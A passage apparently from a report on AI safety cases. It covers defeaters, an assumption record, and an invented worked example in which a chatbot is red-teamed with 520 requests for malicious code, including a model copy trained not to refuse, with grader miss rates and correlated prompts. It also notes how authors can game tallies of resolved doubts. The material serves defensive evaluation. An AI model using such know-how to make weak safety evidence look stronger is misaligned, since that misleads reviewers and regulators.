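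Some numbers in any record are judgements, and critics object that two experts would give different ones. Barrett and colleagues tried to make such judgements reproducible by having 50 copies of the model GPT-4o-mini play experts in 40 roles and revise their estimates over up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions, this panel was better calibrated than the forecasters on the website Metaculus. For seven of eight doubts about the safety case, the panel estimated a 62 to 73 percent chance that the doubt was justified, and repeated runs differed by only a few points. But all 50 simulated experts were the same model, so a systematic error would affect all their estimates, and their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

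A better response to the objection is to name who made each judgement, give their reasons, and show how the result changes with other values. A reader who thinks a grader catches 50 percent of harmful responses, rather than the stated 66 percent, can then redo the calculation.

### Defeaters

A defeater is a doubt about some part of an argument. In their manifesto *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby tell safety case writers to search for defeaters systematically and to record the ones they have answered in the finished case. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types, all of which can apply to a test in which none of 520 prompts produced a harmful response. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a harmful response that another team obtained. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as a finding that the grader misses a fifth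 of harmful responses. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the inference from the evidence, such as a finding that the 520 prompts use only 52 tricks. Most doubts about a likelihood model are undercutting, so a reader who checks only that the count is correct will miss them.

Under Assurance 2.0, an unanswered defeater leaves the claim it affects, and every claim above it, unsupported. The author has to refute the doubt, change the system or the argument, or assess the remaining risk and accept it. An author can rarely refute a doubt about a likelihood model. For example, nobody can prove that 520 prompts are unrelated, although an author can show how much the answer changes if they are related. Most such doubts therefore remain, and Barrett and colleagues found no procedure in Assurance 2.0 for assessing the risk they pose.

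Their example is a claim that monitoring will notice any new type of cyberattack within a day, although some past attacks stayed hidden for weeks. To assess the risk, experts would have to estimate the likelihood and damage of an attack that nobody has thought of yet. They suggest relying more on resilience, which can serve as a fallback bound because it limits the damage whatever the attack is.

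In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) offer a form for documenting each doubt. They drew 16 criteria from 46 papers and grouped them under what, why, who, when, where and how. The card has fields for the assumptions behind the doubt, the event that would trigger it, the monitoring for that event and the risk that remains after mitigation. So far they have tried it in case studies but not with independent users.

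One card describes a drone that combines several sensors to detect other aircraft. The safety argument relies on the sensors backing each other up, but combining them when they are miscalibrated amplifies their shared errors. The card reports late evasive manoeuvres in two of eight test flights and the underlying problem in 15 of 100 missions, but doesn't explain how the flights and missions are related. Two out of eight is compatible with any rate from 3 to 65 percent. A doubt based on counts needs the same statistical fields as a claim.

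Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which an author lists minor doubts and omits serious ones. This improves any tally of answered doubts, such as the Baconian probability described by Diemert and colleagues, which gives the number of resolved defeaters and the total. An author with one serious open doubt can move from 0 of 1 to 9 of 10 by adding nine trivial doubts and answering them.

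In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) give questions for finding such omissions, including whether a safety case leaves out awkward facts or is coherent only because its author narrowed the system's boundary. They also want authors to show that each simplification is "true enough" for the decision. For example, the assumption that prompts are independent is nearly always false, but it does no harm if allowing for dependence would leave the decision unchanged.

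### The assumption record

The record has nine fields. Those marked "synthesis" do not appear in this form in any of the proposals above. The rival result adapts the sensitivity studies that reliability engineers use, and the fallback bound adapts their fallback claims.

| Field | What the author writes | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses | The failure rates that count as dangerous and as safe, for a named system, event and group of users | Kaur |
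| Trials | Trial unit, number of trials, failures, responses per trial, scoring rule and any earlier runs | Kaur; the scoring rule and earlier runs are synthesis |
| Likelihood formula | The rule that turns a failure rate into the probability of the result | Synthesis |
| Dependence | The groups of related trials, their sizes and the correlation within them | Kaur |
| Link to deployment | How far use can differ from the test, and what the test left out | Synthesis; Kaur has a field for the distance between the two |
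| Evidence | The grounds for each assumption, and who judged them | *Assurance 2.0*; Gohar and colleagues |
| Rival result | The same figure under at least one other plausible likelihood model | Synthesis |
| Fallback bound | The highest risk if the assumptions fail, from separate evidence | Synthesis |
| Withdrawal | The observation that would end the claim, and who watches for it | Gohar and colleagues; Barrett and colleagues |

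Only the numbers that could change the decision need a record, and a large safety case may have hundreds of claims but only a few such numbers. Recording only these avoids complete documentation, which Gohar and colleagues concede takes a lot of time.

The rival results also show where further work would be most useful. Barrett and colleagues rank doubts by adding the probability that a doubt is justified to its effect on confidence, then dividing by the effort of resolving it. In their example the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.65 and the effects are 0.08 and 0.03, so the effect barely influences the ranking. For a likelihood model, an author can change each assumption in turn, recompute the result, and start with the assumption that changes it most.

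### From a clean sheet to a claim

In an invented example, a developer tests a chatbot with requests for malicious software and drafts this sentence: "The model produced no harmful outputs in 520 prompts, so the risk of misuse is low." Company policy permits a general release if fewer than 10 percent of such requests get working code. The developer fills in the record as follows.

| Field | Entry |
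|---|---|
| Hypotheses | Dangerous: 10 percent of requests for malicious software get working code. Safe: practically none do. Covers version 3 in ordinary chat, without tools, and users who don't adapt their requests after a refusal. |
| Trials | 520 prompts, one response each. An AI grader flags any response that offers malicious code, and it flagged none. No earlier runs on these prompts. |
| Likelihood formula | Beta-binomial |
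| Dependence | 52 families of ten prompts, with a correlation of 0.5 |
| Link to deployment | No kind of request is more than twice as common in use as in the test |
| Evidence | Correlation: an earlier model's failures, in six families. Grader: caught 40 of 50 known harmful responses, so it may catch as few as 66 percent. Link: three months of logs from the earlier model. |
| Rival result | Prompts in a family always pass or fail together |
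| Fallback bound | 19 percent. A copy of the model trained not to refuse wrote working code in 6 of 60 new tasks, all of the type it was best at. Testers ran the code. |
| Withdrawal | 19 or more working programs in a monthly sample of 200 requests, a new model version, access to tools, or a new attack that works |

The next table gives the upper bound on the share of requests during deployment that get malicious code, calculated with the methods from the check on red-team failure rates. The last row uses a correlation of 1 instead of 0.5.

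| Assumption changed | Changed alone | Combined with the changes above |
|---|---|---|
| None, as in the first draft | 0.57% | 0.57% |
| The grader catches 66 percent of harmful responses, not all | 0.87% | 0.87% |
| Some requests are twice as common in use as in the test | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| Results within a family have a correlation of 0.5 | 2.0% | 5.9% |
| Results within a family are identical | 5.6% | 17% |

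No single change pushes the bound above the 10 percent limit, but the rival model, the grader's misses and the difference in use together do. The decision therefore depends on the correlation, and the only evidence for that comes from six families tested on an earlier model. The likelihood ratio also depends heavily on the correlation. If a dangerous model gives working code in response to 10 percent of requests in use, the clean test result has a likelihood ratio of about 0.006 with a correlation of 0.5, and 0.17 if results within a family are identical.

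The fallback limits how much this doubt can matter. A reviewer who is 80 percent sure that the rate is at most 5.9 percent, and otherwise uses the fallback of 19 percent, puts the chance that the next request gets working code at no more than 8.5 percent. This upper bound stays under the limit only if the reviewer is at least about 70 percent sure.

An author who wanted a reassuring rival could have chosen a correlation of 0.1, which gives 2.5 percent and raises no concern. Fixing the rivals before the test prevents this, and Kaur recommends registering the sampling plan and decision criteria in advance for a similar reason. The record should also include the extreme case, here a correlation of 1, unless evidence excludes it. An outside reviewer should be able to add another rival.

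The following claim survives:

> In ordinary chat without tools, version 3 complies with at most 6 percent of requests for malicious code from users who do not adapt to refusals. This bound assumes a correlation of 0.5 between related prompts, and rises to 17 percent if related prompts always fail together. If the model stopped refusing altogether, at most 19 percent of requests would get working code. The evidence supports a limited release with monthly checks, but not yet a general release.

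The revised case omits "the risk of misuse is low" because a test with 520 prompts doesn't measure how many people will ask for malicious software or how much damage they would do with it. Limiting the claim to chat without tools is legitimate only if the developer actually switches the tools off. Otherwise the author has narrowed the boundary to make the case look coherent. Skilled attackers who adapt to refusals need a separate claim, in which each trial is a whole attack campaign.

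For the monthly check, reviewers take one request for malicious software from each of 200 randomly chosen accounts and run any code in the responses. If the true rate were 5.9 percent, 19 or more working programs would turn up less than 3 percent of the time, so the developer should drop the claim if the count is that high. Six or fewer would support the 5.9 percent bound with 95 percent confidence, without any assumption about families or the grader. A count from 7 to 18 would neither refute the claim nor support it at that confidence, and the developer should not widen the release on that basis because it has the burden of proof.

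The developer could also run a better test, which would settle the matter faster than an argument about six old families. If it found no failures in 260 new families of two prompts, even the bound for identical results would fall to 3.5 percent, with the same grader and the same allowance for differences in use.

### Numbers, ranges and words

A figure such as 5.9 percent can suggest more knowledge than the author has. In the surviving claim, it is rounded to 6 percent and given alongside 17 percent, because a second digit means little when a plausible alternative assumption triples the result. The unrounded figure still belongs in the record so that a reviewer can check the arithmetic.

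A range is better than a single number when plausible assumptions lead to different decisions, as they do here. Averaging 6 and 17 percent would give a figure just above the limit, and the reader would not learn that the decision depends on one measurable correlation.

Words are better than numbers when no count or defensible estimate exists, for example when an auditor explains why planted flaws might be easier to find than natural ones. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), authors will often mitigate doubts until they no longer seem significant and then call their confidence "adequate". That word is enough if the author says which decision the confidence is adequate for. A word such as the DeepMind reviewers' "moderate" is fine if the decision would be the same for every value it could cover. In the chatbot example, "low" might cover both 6 and 17 percent,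 so the author needs the numbers.

Executives don't have to understand the beta-binomial formula. In their 2026 paper on understanding, Barrett and colleagues propose that decision-makers list what they don't understand and mark whether the decision depends on it. Someone deciding on the chatbot could mark the formula as safe to leave to others, but should be able to explain why related prompts weaken the evidence.

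### What the rules and company frameworks require

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a natural place for such a record. Developers can sign this voluntary code to help show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. The Act's duties for developers took effect in August 2025, with enforcement to begin a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

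According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, signatories promise to model and estimate each systemic risk, set criteria for accepting it and decide on that basis whether to proceed. They also promise to send the EU's AI Office a report on a model before putting it on the market. METR's (2025) template, based partly on the code, adds scientific standards for validity and reproducibility, and "appropriate safety margins". To choose an appropriate margin, a developer needs to know how much the estimate changes when its assumptions change, which the rival results show. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) argues that the code requires measurable risk tiers and quantitative indicators but gives too little guidance on turning them into a working system.

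The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) says that appropriate measures will often have to match the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the risk. Read literally, ruling out a risk conclusively is a claim that its probability is zero, which no test can establish, even if it finds no problems. A developer who relies on the exception should have to attach a record.

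Company frameworks are vaguer. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria from risk management in AI and other high-risk industries. The scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. All 12 scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. A company that matched the best framework on every criterion would score 54 percent overall, but only 39 percent on analysing and evaluating risk. Assumption records belong in that area, where developers have fewer good examples to copy than in any other the study covers. The scores measure the companies' written commitments rather than their practice, and they partly reflect the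 assessors' judgement.

California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. Such a law may discourage precision, since a company that promises to act "as appropriate" is harder to fine than one that promises to withdraw a claim after 19 failures. Regulators could reduce this disincentive by treating a company that promptly withdraws its claim as compliant.

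### What an outside reviewer needs to see

Developers have good reasons to keep some test material secret. Published attack prompts can help attackers, and they stop being a useful test once developers train models to refuse them. But the statistical fields of the record don't reveal any prompts. For the chatbot, the developer could publish the formula, the rival results, the fallback bound and a file with one row per prompt that gives only its family number and whether the grader flagged the response. A reviewer could recompute the dependence bounds from that file.

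Other checks require confidential access. The reviewer has to read the prompts to judge whether the 52 families are really different. They also have to label a random sample of responses to test the grader, and compare the test with the usage logs. A list of all runs, including abandoned ones, shows whether the developer kept testing until a clean result appeared. A dated plan shows whether the developer chose the rival models beforehand. The reviewer can then publish whether they confirmed, disputed or could not check each field. Access can change the verdict, as it did with METR's view of Anthropic's monitoring.

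Barrett and colleagues propose that the writers of a safety case criticise it first, followed by colleagues who did not work on it and then by outsiders. They expect the critics' bias towards finding faults to offset much of the writers' bias towards finding the system safe. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system that uncovered a risk of accidental launch. One person involved attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers' lack of a strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

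Lee and colleagues propose that a government body or accredited third party validate each safety case, and that a registry keep the validated versions. An oversight body could then see when a developer changed an assumption, such as lowering a correlation from 0.5 in one model's safety case to 0.1 in another's without new evidence. The public would see less, because under the EU code the full model report goes to the AI Office and signatories publish summaries only "as necessary". A summary of the chatbot's record should keep the 17 percent and the conditions for withdrawal, because a reader who sees only "at most 6 percent" can't tell that the figure depends on six families of prompts.
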